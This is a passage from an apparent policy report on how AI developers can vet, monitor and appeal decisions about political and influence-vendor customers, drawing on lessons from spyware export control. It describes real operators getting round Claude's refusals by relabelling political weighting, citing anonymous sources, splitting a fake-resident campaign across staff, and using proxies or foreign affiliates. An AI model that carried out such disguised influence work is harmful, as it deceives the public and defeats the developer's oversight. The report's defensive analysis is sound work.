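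The easiest evidence to obtain is a signed declaration in which the consultancy names its client and the source of the money, and promises to update the answer if it changes. Signing takes a few minutes and doesn't stop a firm from lying, but it helps a little because the developer can later compare the declaration with the firm's work. If LKM had declared that it had no clients and then published a run of articles favouring one government, Anthropic would have had a specific statement to challenge. The false declaration would also have been a breach in itself, which is easier to prove than an intention to deceive readers.

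A contract or engagement letter is stronger evidence because the client has signed it too. The developer needs only the names of the parties, the dates and a description of the work, so the consultancy can black out the fee and the strategy. At half an hour each, reviewing 2,000 projects would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's time, which a company that sells frontier models can afford. The burden on the customer may be greater, because campaigns guard their plans closely and many consultancies promise their clients confidentiality. Even a genuine contract can mislead if the client it names is a front for someone else.

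The developer can compare these papers with public registers. American lobbying firms must name their clients every quarter, along with organisations that help to fund and direct the lobbying. These filings could reveal the energy company behind a trade association's campaign. But the federal law covers contacts with officials, so a firm that only writes posts for the public may have nothing to report.

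Foreign-agent registers fit the ministry's case better. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign principal must register with the Justice Department and file their contracts, which anyone can read. Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which started in July 2025, requires registration when a foreign power directs someone to carry out political influence work in the UK. Both have exemptions, rely on firms to register themselves, and cover only work done inside the country. LKM worked from France and BBS from Istanbul, so the American register would probably have covered neither, even though LKM wrote for American readers.

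A register is therefore much more useful for disproving a customer's claims than for confirming them. If a consultancy declares that all its clients are domestic and the Justice Department's files contain its contract with a foreign ministry, the developer knows the declaration is false. If the files contain nothing, the consultancy may have no foreign clients, but it may also be exempt from registering, work through an office abroad, or be hiding a client. The search is free and takes a few minutes, so it is worth doing for every declared project, but a developer shouldn't accept an empty result in place of a contract.

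The declaration and the search are probably enough for most political clients. A vendor could reasonably ask for the contract too when the client is abroad, when the client works through an intermediary, or when the answers are inconsistent. Even then, the person who signs may be sincere but wrong. The local researchers at Dark Clark's think tank would probably have given a wrong answer in good faith if anyone had asked them who was behind it.

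## Rating a client's risk and setting conditions of access

Once a developer knows who a customer is and who is paying for the work, it has to decide whether to serve the customer and on what terms. Spyware companies have faced this decision for more than a decade, and their experience is useful mainly because so much went wrong. Several promised to vet their buyers carefully, but outsiders later found their software on journalists' phones.

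### Questions for the seller

Reporters covering the Arab Spring of 2011 found that Western companies had sold surveillance equipment to governments accused of serious abuses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, responded with a KYC proposal, *How Technology Companies Can Avoid Being "Repression's Little Helper"*. It would have each company put a named person in charge of investigating a government buyer, before the sale and for as long as the relationship lasted.

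The investigator would study the buyer's surveillance laws, published human-rights reports, and the abuses that the technology made possible. They would also read what the buyer and the company's salespeople had said about the technology's use. EFF had in mind a lawsuit against Cisco. Some of the most troubling evidence in that case was Cisco's own presentations, which marketed its help against the "Falun Gong Evil Religion" in China. In a white paper the next year, EFF stressed the buyer's technical questions and requests for customisation. These would help in assessing influence vendors too. If a customer asks a developer's support staff how to run a thousand accounts from different IP addresses, the staff learn more about the customer's business than they could from its registration certificate.

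Under EFF's proposal, a company would refuse a sale if it could reasonably foresee abuse, or if the buyer wouldn't accept a contract that stated the intended use and allowed audits. Outsiders would verify the process, and employees who skipped it would suffer in their careers. The proposal is voluntary. EFF did not join the calls for direct legislation, partly because it recognised how hard the rules would be to write.

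EFF's model was American export law. The Commerce Department gives exporters a list of red flags, such as a buyer who won't explain what a product is for, has no obvious need for it, or turns down the usual installation and training. An exporter that sees no red flag can generally take the buyer's word. An exporter that sees one has to ask about it, and refuses the sale only if the answer is bad. Exporters can't escape the duty to ask by avoiding information that might reveal a red flag.

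The Commerce Department still uses this approach for most goods but has become stricter about advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November, requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect owners from China and other listed countries.

### Licences for spyware

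Under export licensing, a government decides whether a sale may go ahead, instead of the seller. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) need a licence. In 2013 it added to its list systems for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", which covers certain types of spyware. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says a licence application should include the product, its specifications, the purchaser, the end use and the end user, if different from the purchaser. Political screening also needs to distinguish the purchaser from the end user, because an agency may buy access to a model for a client it hasn't named.

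Security researchers pointed out that the 2013 wording also covered tools they legitimately used to test networks and report vulnerabilities. Explanatory notes in 2017 exempted reporting vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, but not all network testing. The United States didn't apply the controls until 2022. Recommendations published by New America, a think tank, warned that the controls would also need KYC guidance, red flags and checks after the sale.

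The controls are still on the Wassenaar list, but each state decides which licences to grant, and the group doesn't recommend a human-rights test for dual-use goods. Additions to the list require consensus among members, including Russia, and agreement has become harder to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

The EU made the Wassenaar list binding on its members, and its 2021 dual-use regulation went further. A member state must refuse a licence for exports to an army, security service or similar body if there is a clear risk that the product might help with internal repression. Article 5 of the regulation also covers surveillance products that aren't on the list, if they may be intended for repression or serious human-rights violations. A government can tell the exporter to apply for a licence, or the exporter can notify the government after checking its customer.

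Bromley and Brockmann (2026) write in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* that nobody had reported either of these happening by March 2026. They suggest that the narrow wording may be one reason. Another is probably that an exporter that investigates its customer thoroughly may have to report its own sale.

Bromley and Brockmann also point out that a private company that uses spyware on a state's behalf might escape the EU's human-rights test. An influence vendor working for a ministry is in much the same position. Britain's rules for embargoed countries, amended in 2022, also cover companies that buy or use products for the police or intelligence services. A developer should copy the British approach and rate the vendor and the ministry together.

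Export law is also poorly suited to cloud services. States disagree about whether a customer who uses spyware on the seller's server, without downloading it, has received an export. The June order against Fable 5 raised the same problem. The EU is working on common guidelines, but for now a developer can't rely on export licensing to screen its clients.

### Blacklisting the seller

In November 2021 the Commerce Department put two Israeli spyware makers, NSO Group and Candiru, on its Entity List. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains that an American company now needs a licence to supply either of them with US technology, and that Commerce refuses by default. The listing punishes NSO for its customers' behaviour by making it harder for NSO to buy the computers and software it needs, but doesn't forbid it to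 sell spyware. NSO was still trying to get off the list in early 2026.

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to get governments to agree on rules for the whole trade. It produced a voluntary code for states (Pall Mall Process, 2025), which 27 had signed by November 2026. Signatories pledge to license exports only for a specific end user and a defined lawful purpose.

On 11 November 2026, 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed a second set of guidelines, this one for commercial hacking firms themselves. Under these guidelines, firms should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. They are also voluntary and carry no penalties. According to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026), any pressure to comply will have to come from the governments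 that buy the tools and license their export.

*Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reported that human-rights groups had wanted more, including compulsory kill switches and stronger checks on buyers. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) called for binding rules, and the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) found a further gap around brokers and resellers. It is too early to tell whether the guidelines will change how companies choose their customers, and it may be difficult to tell later because governments have no shared system for reporting what they do about either document.

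### What NSO and Paragon promised

NSO's vetting looked thorough on paper. It sold its Pegasus spyware only to government agencies, its contracts limited use to terrorism and serious crime, and Israel's defence ministry had to approve exports. In September 2019 it adopted a human-rights policy. In its first transparency report, in June 2021, NSO listed 60 customers in 40 countries. The company said it had turned down more than $300 million of business on human-rights grounds and had cut off five customers since 2016.

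Less than three weeks later, an international group of news organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation into the journalists, activists and politicians whom NSO's customers had apparently picked as targets. The new policy did not stop the abuse. The research groups Citizen Lab and Access Now found that Pegasus had infected the phones of 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador between July 2020 and November 2021, including 22 people who worked for the news outlet El Faro.

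NSO's defence was that its customers operated Pegasus and that it couldn't see whom they targeted. If someone complained, NSO could ask the customer for its records.

NSO changed its behaviour under outside pressure. In the year after the US listing, it cut about 100 jobs and said it would concentrate on NATO countries. WhatsApp sued NSO over attacks on about 1,400 of its users. An American court found NSO liable in December 2024, and in October 2025 a judge barred it from targeting WhatsApp again.

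Paragon, another Israeli company, presented itself as the ethical alternative. It licensed its Graphite spyware mainly to the United States and allied democracies, under terms that prohibited targeting journalists and activists. In January 2025, WhatsApp notified roughly 90 users that they had been targeted with Graphite. They included Francesco Cancellato, who edits an Italian news site, and Luca Casarini, who runs a charity that rescues migrants at sea.

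Paragon ended its Italian contracts soon afterwards. It later said it did so because Italy had declined its offer to help find out whether Italian agencies had spied on Cancellato. A parliamentary committee found that the agencies had lawfully monitored some of the activists, but found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato.

### What a model developer can learn from them

Both companies had good rules about end use but relied on the customer to reveal a breach. A model developer is in a better position because the work usually runs through its own service or a cloud partner's, so someone other than the customer can keep a record. It gives up this advantage if it sells a client access on terms that nobody keeps the prompts. It should therefore not offer those terms for high-risk political work, whatever the client promises.

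Vetting can also be expensive for the seller. NSO estimated that cutting off five customers had cost it over $100 million, or about $20 million each. Most political consultancies are worth far less to a model developer, so the developer probably has less financial incentive to keep a risky one. It may instead be tempted to refuse small clients whenever vetting them takes a few hours. A ministry that might buy access for an entire civil service would be much harder to turn down because, like NSO's customers, it could bring in far more revenue.

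State customers are hard to rate because they pass every identity check. Paragon's rule about democracies did not keep its spyware away from journalists, so a country's good reputation isn't enough to make a client low-risk. Legality isn't enough either, since the Italian committee considered the monitoring of activists lawful. EFF's proposal looked at the government's overall record and at the part of the government that would use the technology. A developer can similarly treat a health ministry's vaccination office differently from the same government's interior ministry.

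Governments may also use models through individuals. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* describes a consultant for Mali's security authorities who used Claude to build a system that collected data from mobile operators and compiled files on people. Anthropic banned the accounts involved in such operations, but Mali ran the system on other models. NSO's customers could also switch to a competitor, but they could not download a free copy.

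### Where the comparison with spyware fails

A model developer has millions of customers and no embassies to consult, so it can't review each customer as closely as governments can review spyware exports. Spyware has few sellers and few buyers. Bromley and Maletta found 43 spyware makers worldwide, in 18 countries, and EU states handled between 7 and 25 licences or applications for intrusion software in a typical year. An official can spend weeks on each and ask the foreign ministry, the intelligence services and the embassy in the buyer's country for advice.

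Spyware has one narrow purpose, whereas a language model has many uses, and even the political ones are mostly lawful. EFF considered KYC reasonable only in the "limited context" of sophisticated technology sold to countries at risk of repression.

A red flag is weaker evidence of abuse when few clients are abusive. Suppose a flag appears in 80 percent of abusive customers and 5 percent of honest ones. If a spyware company has 60 customers and 20 are abusive, the flag will appear in 16 abusive customers and 2 honest ones, so the company could reasonably refuse everyone with the flag. If a model developer has 5,000 political clients and 10 are running covert campaigns, the same flag will appear in 8 of the 10 and about 250 honest clients. About 97 percent of the clients refused under the same policy would be honest, so the developer should ask a question first.

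### Vetted access in cybersecurity and biology

AI developers already give some customers more access than others. RUSI traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners, partly out of concern about disinformation. Most current programmes are for cybersecurity.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Ordinary safeguards may block someone who asks a model to find a weakness in a program, because an attacker would make the same request. Under the programme, individuals could verify their identity, companies could apply for a whole team, and researchers who needed the most permissive models could ask for an invitation. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was more selective, giving chosen organisations a model that the public couldn't use, to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic later expanded the group.

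OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it would offer a less restricted version of GPT-5 to life-science organisations after vetting their biosafety and security controls and their planned work. A university laboratory could then get help with a pathogen that the model would refuse to discuss with an unvetted user.

These programmes give customers a good reason to cooperate, since those who pass get something others can't have. Writing a leaflet doesn't require a special model, so a developer would have to offer political consultancies something else. The best candidates are high-volume use, software that sends messages automatically, and permission to build campaign tools for other organisations. Small clients who never ask for these could keep ordinary access.

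RUSI asks who sets the access tiers, by what published criteria, and what someone denied a higher tier can do about it. Some security researchers were unsure what kind of access they had received. This uncertainty would be worse in politics, where a party that got a lower tier than its rival would suspect bias. Developers should publish the criteria for political clients before the first application arrives, even though this will help a few dishonest applicants prepare their answers.

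### How to rate a project

*Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), from the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), sets out what banks and other firms should collect from customers at three levels of checks, called simplified, standard and enhanced due diligence. A developer could use the same levels. Political clients outside the scope of screening would get the simplified check, which might require only a working payment method. Clients in scope would start at standard and move to enhanced if one of the answers below raised concern.

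| Question | Lowers concern | Raises concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who is paying? | A client named in the contract and on the published message | An unnamed client, or one behind an intermediary |
| Is a government involved? | No, or it acts openly | Yes, and readers won't know |
| What will the model do? | Draft text for a person to edit | Run accounts, post by itself or power tools for others |
| Who gets the messages? | People who signed up to hear from the sender | Strangers who can't tell who sent them |
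| Who might get hurt? | Nobody in particular | Named critics, activists or a minority |
| What is the customer's record? | Consistent answers and a public history | An earlier ban, or answers that contradict each other |

The table leaves out the customer's country. Banks in Britain must apply enhanced checks to customers established in listed high-risk countries, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). That rule makes sense if a country supervises its banks badly, but a customer's country is weak evidence of who is behind a political message. LKM was French, and a Russian passport may belong to an exile. Sanctions are an exception because the developer must comply with them. OFSI's *What are UK financial sanctions?*, a checklist from the British sanctions office, recommends repeating sanctions checks during the relationship.

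A developer should refuse a project if the agency can name its client but won't. The agency's other answers should determine how closely the developer looks at the project and which conditions it sets. Giving each answer zero, one or two points for risk and adding them up would be inadequate, because an agency that hid its client but answered everything else perfectly would score only two out of twelve, and a developer might easily approve it.

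### Conditions and how they work

A volume cap limits how much text a client can generate in a month. The developer asks what the client plans to publish, estimates the tokens needed and sets the cap at perhaps twice that amount, to allow for rewriting. A client that reaches the cap has to explain what changed. The cap applies equally to honest and dishonest text, but it makes it harder to turn a small approved project into a large one.

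A ban on automated distribution requires a person to approve each message before it goes out. This would have ruled out the Bangladeshi operator's program for scheduling videos a month ahead. The developer can often see when a customer connects a model directly to social media accounts, but not what happens after the customer copies the text into another program. The ban therefore relies partly on the client's promise, which has the same weakness as NSO's. The ban is still useful because a client caught breaking it can't claim to have misunderstood.

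Client disclosure can mean telling the developer or telling the public. A contract in the developer's files helps the developer check the work but doesn't inform readers of the finished article. Where the rules forbid hidden sponsors, the client's name should also appear with the message.

Audit rights let the developer ask where the text ended up. The client would provide a list of its websites and accounts and a sample of what it published, and the developer would compare these with its own records. If an agency declared two newspapers but the same text appeared on 70 unfamiliar news sites, it would have to explain the discrepancy. Audits work best when the developer chooses the sample, since a dishonest client would choose its most respectable articles.

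Permission should also expire on a set date and cover only one client and one project, much as the Pall Mall code ties an export licence to one end user and purpose. Otherwise an agency could get approval for a housing charity and use it for a ministry.

### Three invented applicants

All three applicants below want to use a model from a developer that, unlike OpenAI, allows open campaigning.

| | Party committee | Agency with a foreign client | Dissident group |
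|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Standard | Enhanced; no access until it names the client | Enhanced |
| Volume cap | Twice the declared plan | Twice the declared plan, for this project only | 4.5 million tokens a month |
| Distribution | Automatic to its own mailing list; no undeclared accounts | A person approves each item; declared outlets only | Members post by hand on one declared channel |
| Client disclosure | Party's name on every message | Client's name in the developer's files and on every article | Sources of funding, but no members' names |
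| Audit rights | Samples on request | Checks of published articles every three months | Comparison of the public channel with the developer's records |
| Expiry | One month after the election | End of the contract | Six months, renewable |

The party committee wants to email 400,000 supporters before a regional election, which puts it in scope. The electoral commission's register lists the committee and its treasurer. The committee is acting on its own behalf and pays from an account in its own name. The recipients signed up for its emails, and every message carries the party's name. None of the answers raises concern, so the rating stays at standard.

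The developer still has to ask how the committee will write the emails. Forty versions of a 300-token email, for different groups of supporters, take 12,000 tokens, while a separate email for each supporter takes 120 million. The committee has declared forty versions, so a sudden rise into the millions would break the cap and lead the developer to ask why. The condition on undeclared accounts is there because registration doesn't prove that the committee will behave well. Parties in Indonesia, for example, openly hired "buzzer" agencies.

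The agency, a registered company in Brussels, wants to write articles supporting a mining law in another country. It pays its bills, and checks on its owners found no problems. But on the form it describes its client as "a confidential industry body". That is a red flag, so the developer asks for the contract. The contract is with a second agency abroad, which raises more concern because that agency is obviously working for somebody else.

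The developer then asks who is ultimately paying, and what it does next depends on the answer:

1. The agency refuses to answer. The developer turns down the mining project but continues to serve the agency's other clients, unless it finds evidence of deception there too.

2. The agency names a foreign ministry but wants to keep the name from readers. The developer refuses this as well, because the project would hide its sponsor.

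3. The agency names the ministry and agrees to print its name on every article. The developer checks the ministry and both agencies against sanctions lists, looks for any foreign-agent registration the work requires, and confirms the ministry's role with a letter from the ministry itself. If everything matches, it can approve the project under the conditions in the table.

Foreign governments can be acceptable clients, although some developers would prefer to refuse them all. Governments often lobby each other openly, and a reader who knows that a ministry paid for an article can judge it accordingly. A total ban would also give an agency working for a foreign government another reason to lie about its client.

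The dissident group publishes reports on corruption in its home country under a shared pen name, and 60,000 people read its channel. It wants help with editing and translation. Its members won't give their names because they have relatives at home. The group has no company, register entry or bank account in its name. Judged by documents alone, its application is the worst of the three.

The developer can send the group a random phrase to post on the channel for a few minutes, which proves that the applicant controls the channel. It can also read several years of old posts to see whether the group's interests have changed suddenly. A press-freedom organisation that knows the members could confirm that they are real and explain how they pay for their work, without naming them. Readers know that the pen name is a pen name, so using it is different from inventing a journalist with a false face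 and biography.

The group could still be a front. The MEK network belonged to a real exile organisation, and its operators still had Claude imitate a living activist. A government could also secretly pay a small group without the press-freedom organisation knowing. The developer therefore rates the group at the enhanced level and gives it limited access. The gate on client identity doesn't apply as it did to the agency, because the group has explained its funding and is hiding only its members. If the group refused to discuss its funding, the developer should turn it down too. Fairness is part of deciding whether such people deserve tighter limits than a registered party.

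The monthly cap is twice the group's planned use. Ten posts a day at 500 tokens each, in three languages and with five drafts of each, take 75,000 tokens a day, or 2.25 million a month, so the cap is 4.5 million. At that rate, LKM's articles, at roughly 18 million tokens, would have taken four months. A patient operator could accept that, or try to get several groups approved at once, but each group would need its own channel, history and someone willing to vouch for it.

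## Monitoring use, withdrawing access and hearing appeals

When a developer approves a political project, it has only the client's description of the planned work. Monitoring compares that description with what the client then does. This is easier than searching for propaganda in general because the reviewer can check use against a stated plan. For example, a party committee that declared 40 versions of an email and then asks for 40,000 has departed from its plan, whatever the emails contain.

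### Signals and their innocent explanations

Most of the signals below appeared in the influence operations that Anthropic disrupted in 2026, but all of them also appear in honest work. The last signal is included as a precaution, because a client can change after passing every check.

| Signal | What it may mean | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templated bulk output | A content mill like LKM, whose prompts fixed the format and the exact length | A charity is writing to 200 constituencies | Where the text appeared |
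| Many personas | Invented reporters or residents | A campaign is training canvassers through role-play | Whether any persona appeared in public as a real person |
| Opposite positions for different audiences | A vendor that writes for whoever pays | A candidate is rehearsing for a debate | Who published each version, and under what name |
| Linked accounts | One operator avoiding limits or a ban | Colleagues share an office connection and a company card | Whether one account continues another's work |
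| Changed ownership or payment | A new, undeclared sponsor | The firm has merged or changed banks | Whether the paying client has changed too |

Combining signals can greatly reduce the number of honest clients flagged. In the earlier example of 5,000 political clients, a single flag caught eight of the ten covert clients and about 250 honest ones. If the developer waits for two such flags, and they are independent, it catches six or seven of the covert clients and only about 12 honest ones. But real signals are not independent. An agency that sends templated mail for many customers will probably also have several accounts and varied political positions, so the actual number of honest clients flagged would be higher.

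Some signals are weak evidence of misuse because they are so common. The operators Anthropic described asked Claude to remove the marks of automated writing and kept lists of words it should avoid, but many ordinary copywriters do the same. It is harder to explain innocently why one of the Russian state-media staff, after Claude had marked some claims as unverified, told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Even then, an editor who had since checked the claims could have given the same instruction.

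### Refusals and monitoring

A model's refusal takes effect immediately, takes no staff time and applies even to unscreened customers. But the model usually judges only the current conversation, and a determined user can reword the request. When Claude objected to the political weighting in a scheme for scoring radio staff in the Central African Republic, the coordinator gave the weighting a neutral label and kept the scoring. After Claude refused to name real people as militants, the coordinator tried attributing the claims to anonymous sources. A reviewer learns more from seeing the refused and reworded requests together than from seeing either alone.

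In April 2026 Anthropic published tests of how well its models handle election prompts and influence operations. On 600 single prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time, making about one mistake. Anthropic also simulated influence operations in multi-turn conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of real operators. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time in these simulations, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90 percent of the time.

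The second pair of figures is more relevant to influence vendors, who can keep trying. An operator with an independent 6 percent chance of success in each conversation would have a 71 percent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough illustration. However, nineteen failed attempts should be quite visible to anyone monitoring the account.

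Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign by themselves. With training and safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, and no other model tested did so. Refusals therefore matter more now than they did when models couldn't do the work, although Anthropic thought these models would still need substantial human direction.

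Newer models seem to do better. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 on a new set of multi-turn election tests. It also found that the model handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to every conversation, than through the API without those instructions. Professional vendors are more likely to use the API, so the Claude.ai results may overstate how well the model handles harmful requests from them.

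None of these tests can show what happens when a client splits up the work. Suppose a vendor wants fifty fake residents to oppose a new power line. One employee asks a model for short character biographies for a training exercise. Another asks for fifty comments about electricity prices in different styles, and a third asks for a program to schedule posts. A model that helped with all three would be responding appropriately each time, and one that refused would probably score lower on the legitimate half of Anthropic's 600 prompts. The evidence of deception is in how the vendor combines the results, which may happen on a computer that no developer can see.

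Monitoring can connect the three requests if they come from one organisation, but not if the vendor sends each to a different developer. Even a complete record might not be enough, because a genuine residents' group could make the same requests. To tell the vendor from a genuine group, the developer needs the declaration of who is paying and a sample of what the client published.

### From a question to a ban

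A signal should normally lead to a question first. Take the Brussels agency that wanted to support a foreign mining law, and suppose that the developer approved articles carrying the ministry's name. Two months later, half of the agency's requests are for statements in the voices of local farmers. The developer could respond in five steps:

1. Query. It describes the mismatch and gives the agency two working days to explain, without changing its access. The farmers might be characters in a radio play that the ministry openly sponsors.

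2. Re-verification. If the explanation is incomplete, the developer checks the client, the owners and the source of payment again. A failed identity check proves little by itself. Anthropic lists blurry photographs and expired documents among the causes and lets users try again.

3. Limits. While it waits for documents, the developer lowers the project's volume cap and switches off any automatic posting. The agency's other projects continue as before.

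4. Suspension. If published samples present the farmers as real people, the developer suspends the project and preserves its records.

5. Ban. If the agency's managers knew about the deception, the developer bans the organisation as well as the account.

If a developer bans only the account, a colleague can open another. Anthropic removed both the account and the organisation in the LKM and Central African cases. But an organisation-wide ban also affects people who did nothing wrong, such as agency staff who work for retail clients, so it should require evidence against the firm and not just against one employee. Ownership records from the original screening can then show whether a new company belongs to the same people.

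The developer should suspend access immediately if someone could get hurt. In the MEK case, spending two days on correspondence first would have left the impersonated activist's contacts inside Iran in danger for two more days.

Asking questions also warns a dishonest client. Partly for this reason, banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have reported them. A developer can reduce the problem by saving the relevant records before it writes to the client. Otherwise, if it normally deletes records after 30 days, the client could use up much of that time by answering slowly.

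Companies already use some of these graduated measures. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), filed with Brazil's electoral court in August, describes automated warnings, restricted features, limits on access, suspension and deactivation. However, the plan mainly covers ChatGPT and leaves out the API and business uses. OpenAI also lets users appeal a warning, before they have lost any features or access. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their entire account pass certain thresholds. For an agency with forty-one projects, such a warning would be much more useful if it identified the project responsible.

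### Sharing leads without sharing a blacklist

A banned vendor that moves to another developer has no history there. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan marketer shows how a lead can help. Anthropic has also published indicators from the LKM case, including a technical identifier that ties the network to one deployment and a sample of its fake news sites with their matching X accounts. Other developers can search their own records for these indicators, and social media companies can look for the accounts, which Anthropic cannot remove itself.

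A shared list of banned customers would be easier to use but more dangerous. Suppose one developer wrongly bans a consultancy, and two others ban it because it is on the list. A fourth developer may mistake the three bans for independent findings, although there was only one investigation. The consultancy would have to appeal to each company separately, and might lose each appeal because the other bans were still in place.

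Developers can avoid most of this by sharing evidence instead of verdicts. A useful lead would contain the domains, the account identifiers, the dates and a description of the behaviour. The recipient would check its own service for matching activity and act only if it found some. Leads should expire, perhaps after a year, and the sender should keep a list of recipients so that it can send a correction if the client wins an appeal.

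Election authorities could be useful partners too. According to Courthouse News, Brazil's electoral court has exchanged information with social media companies since 2018 but had no such arrangement with OpenAI ahead of the 2026 election. The court required compliance plans from platforms with more than 5 million Brazilian users, although Tech Policy Press reported doubts about whether it could follow them up. One of the court's rules covers detecting coordinated fake accounts and reporting them to the court. OpenAI argued in its plan that this rule didn't apply because ChatGPT is not a social network, which is a fair description. The plan also lists a duty to report extraordinary risks within three days of identifying them, which might cover a serious enough influence operation.

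Sharing customer files with governments needs more care than sharing them with companies. A dissident group's file might name the organisation that vouched for the group, and the government asking for the file could be the one the group writes about.

### A fair appeal

Developers will suspend some accounts by mistake, sometimes many at once. OpenAI acknowledged an issue that caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) dates the incident to 5 June and records that OpenAI resolved it in 2 hours and 42 minutes. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, the user rvarella complained that OpenAI was denying appeals without explanation after a bug of this kind. A reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts.

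An appeal should give a suspended political client five things, which Anthropic and OpenAI currently offer only in part.

| | Suggested minimum | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Immediate, to a named contact | Shows the ban or hold when the user logs in | "May notify" the user |
| Reasons | The rule, the project and the dates | Publishes general grounds for bans | May include details and reasons |
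| Reviewer | A person who did not make the first decision | Its Safeguards team; no promise of a new reviewer | Its own team; no promise of a new reviewer |
| Deadline | 24 hours in the last 30 days before a vote, otherwise five working days | None stated | None stated |
| Published figures | Political suspensions, appeals, reversals and waiting times | Totals for all bans, appeals and reversals | No worldwide totals on its transparency page |

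Clients need to know why they lost access so that they can correct any mistake. A developer in Kazakhstan wrote in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* that OpenAI had closed their organisation's account in March 2026 without naming a violation. The developer, who gives only one side of the dispute, says that they answered an AI support agent's questions and that OpenAI refused the appeal within 24 hours and ruled out another. Poor explanations for suspended social media accounts were also among the main complaints to Germany's platform regulator in 2025, according to heise online's *DSA Report*.

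A dishonest vendor could also learn from full reasons how to avoid detection next time. In its notice, the developer can state that it suspended the mining project because articles published between two dates hid their sponsor, without revealing which technical clue led it to the articles. The reviewer should still see the whole file.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company will reverse its action if an appeal succeeds, but sets no deadline for a decision. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* promises prompt reviews but warns that complex cases, which are likely to include disputes over a hidden political sponsor, may take longer. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, likewise offers a reply "as soon as possible" in Kimi's *Account suspension & appeals*. Anthropic has warned that its responses are slower than normal.

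A late decision can be as bad for a campaign as a wrong one. OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions* gives both sides 60 days to settle before either may begin arbitration. A campaign that filed a dispute on 1 October 2026 would have had to wait until 30 November to begin arbitration, almost four weeks after the US midterms.

A 24-hour deadline for appeals would be hard to meet for all users, since Anthropic received about 280 appeals a day in the second half of 2025. It is more realistic for screened political clients, because the developer already has their contracts and knows whom to call. Unless someone is at risk, a developer that misses the deadline could restore a small monthly allowance for text that a person will check before publication. A dishonest client would gain a little from this, but much less than an honest campaign would lose if it went silent in its final week.

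In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and granted about 1,000 of 35,000 appeals. In the second half, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The success rate for appeals rose slightly, from 2.9 to 3.3 percent. These figures don't show how many bans were wrong, because most banned users never appealed and Anthropic judged the appeals itself. They also don't distinguish campaign consultancies from spammers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives worldwide figures for government requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans or appeals.

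Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers a possible outside check. It lets independent bodies resolve complaints, including those about account suspensions, as Jahangir explains. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers to this procedure and covers ChatGPT but not the API. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, hears disputes about six social media services and no AI developer, according to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*. An API customer would probably need a right to outside review in its contract, and the developer would have to let the reviewer see the client's file in confidence.

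## Resellers, proxy accounts and models outside the screen

A client that loses its appeal or never files one may still be able to get a model. Suppose the Brussels agency tells the developer that its client is a foreign ministry but insists on hiding the ministry's name from readers, so the developer refuses the mining project. The agency still has at least six ways to continue the project.

| Route | Who could check the agency | What the developer can still do |
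|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplace | The cloud company | Tell the cloud company about the refusal, if their contract allows it |
| Software product built on the API | The firm that sells the product | Make screening a condition of that firm's access |
| Affiliate abroad | The developer, if it asks who controls the affiliate | Extend the refusal to companies under the same control |
| Proxy service | Nobody with a reason to | Find and ban the accounts behind the service |
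| Stolen credentials | Nobody, because the records describe the victim | Notice unusual use and warn the victim |
| Open-weight model | At most, a company that hosts the model | Almost nothing after the release |

The agency could use the cloud marketplace, the software product or the affiliate under its real name, without lying to anyone. The developer's rules would still apply. As Cornelißen points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic's policy also covers customers who get Claude through cloud providers and resellers, and people who use products built on it. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers from letting their users break its policies. But the cloud company wouldn't learn from these rules that a developer had just refused the agency, and it may have no reason to ask about a ministry.

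### Affiliates abroad

Chinese technology companies have used this route more than anyone else. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms accused of ties to the Chinese military, and Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. According to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, the sales were legal because the restrictions applied to particular places and named companies, and a Singapore-registered subsidiary counted as a Singaporean business.

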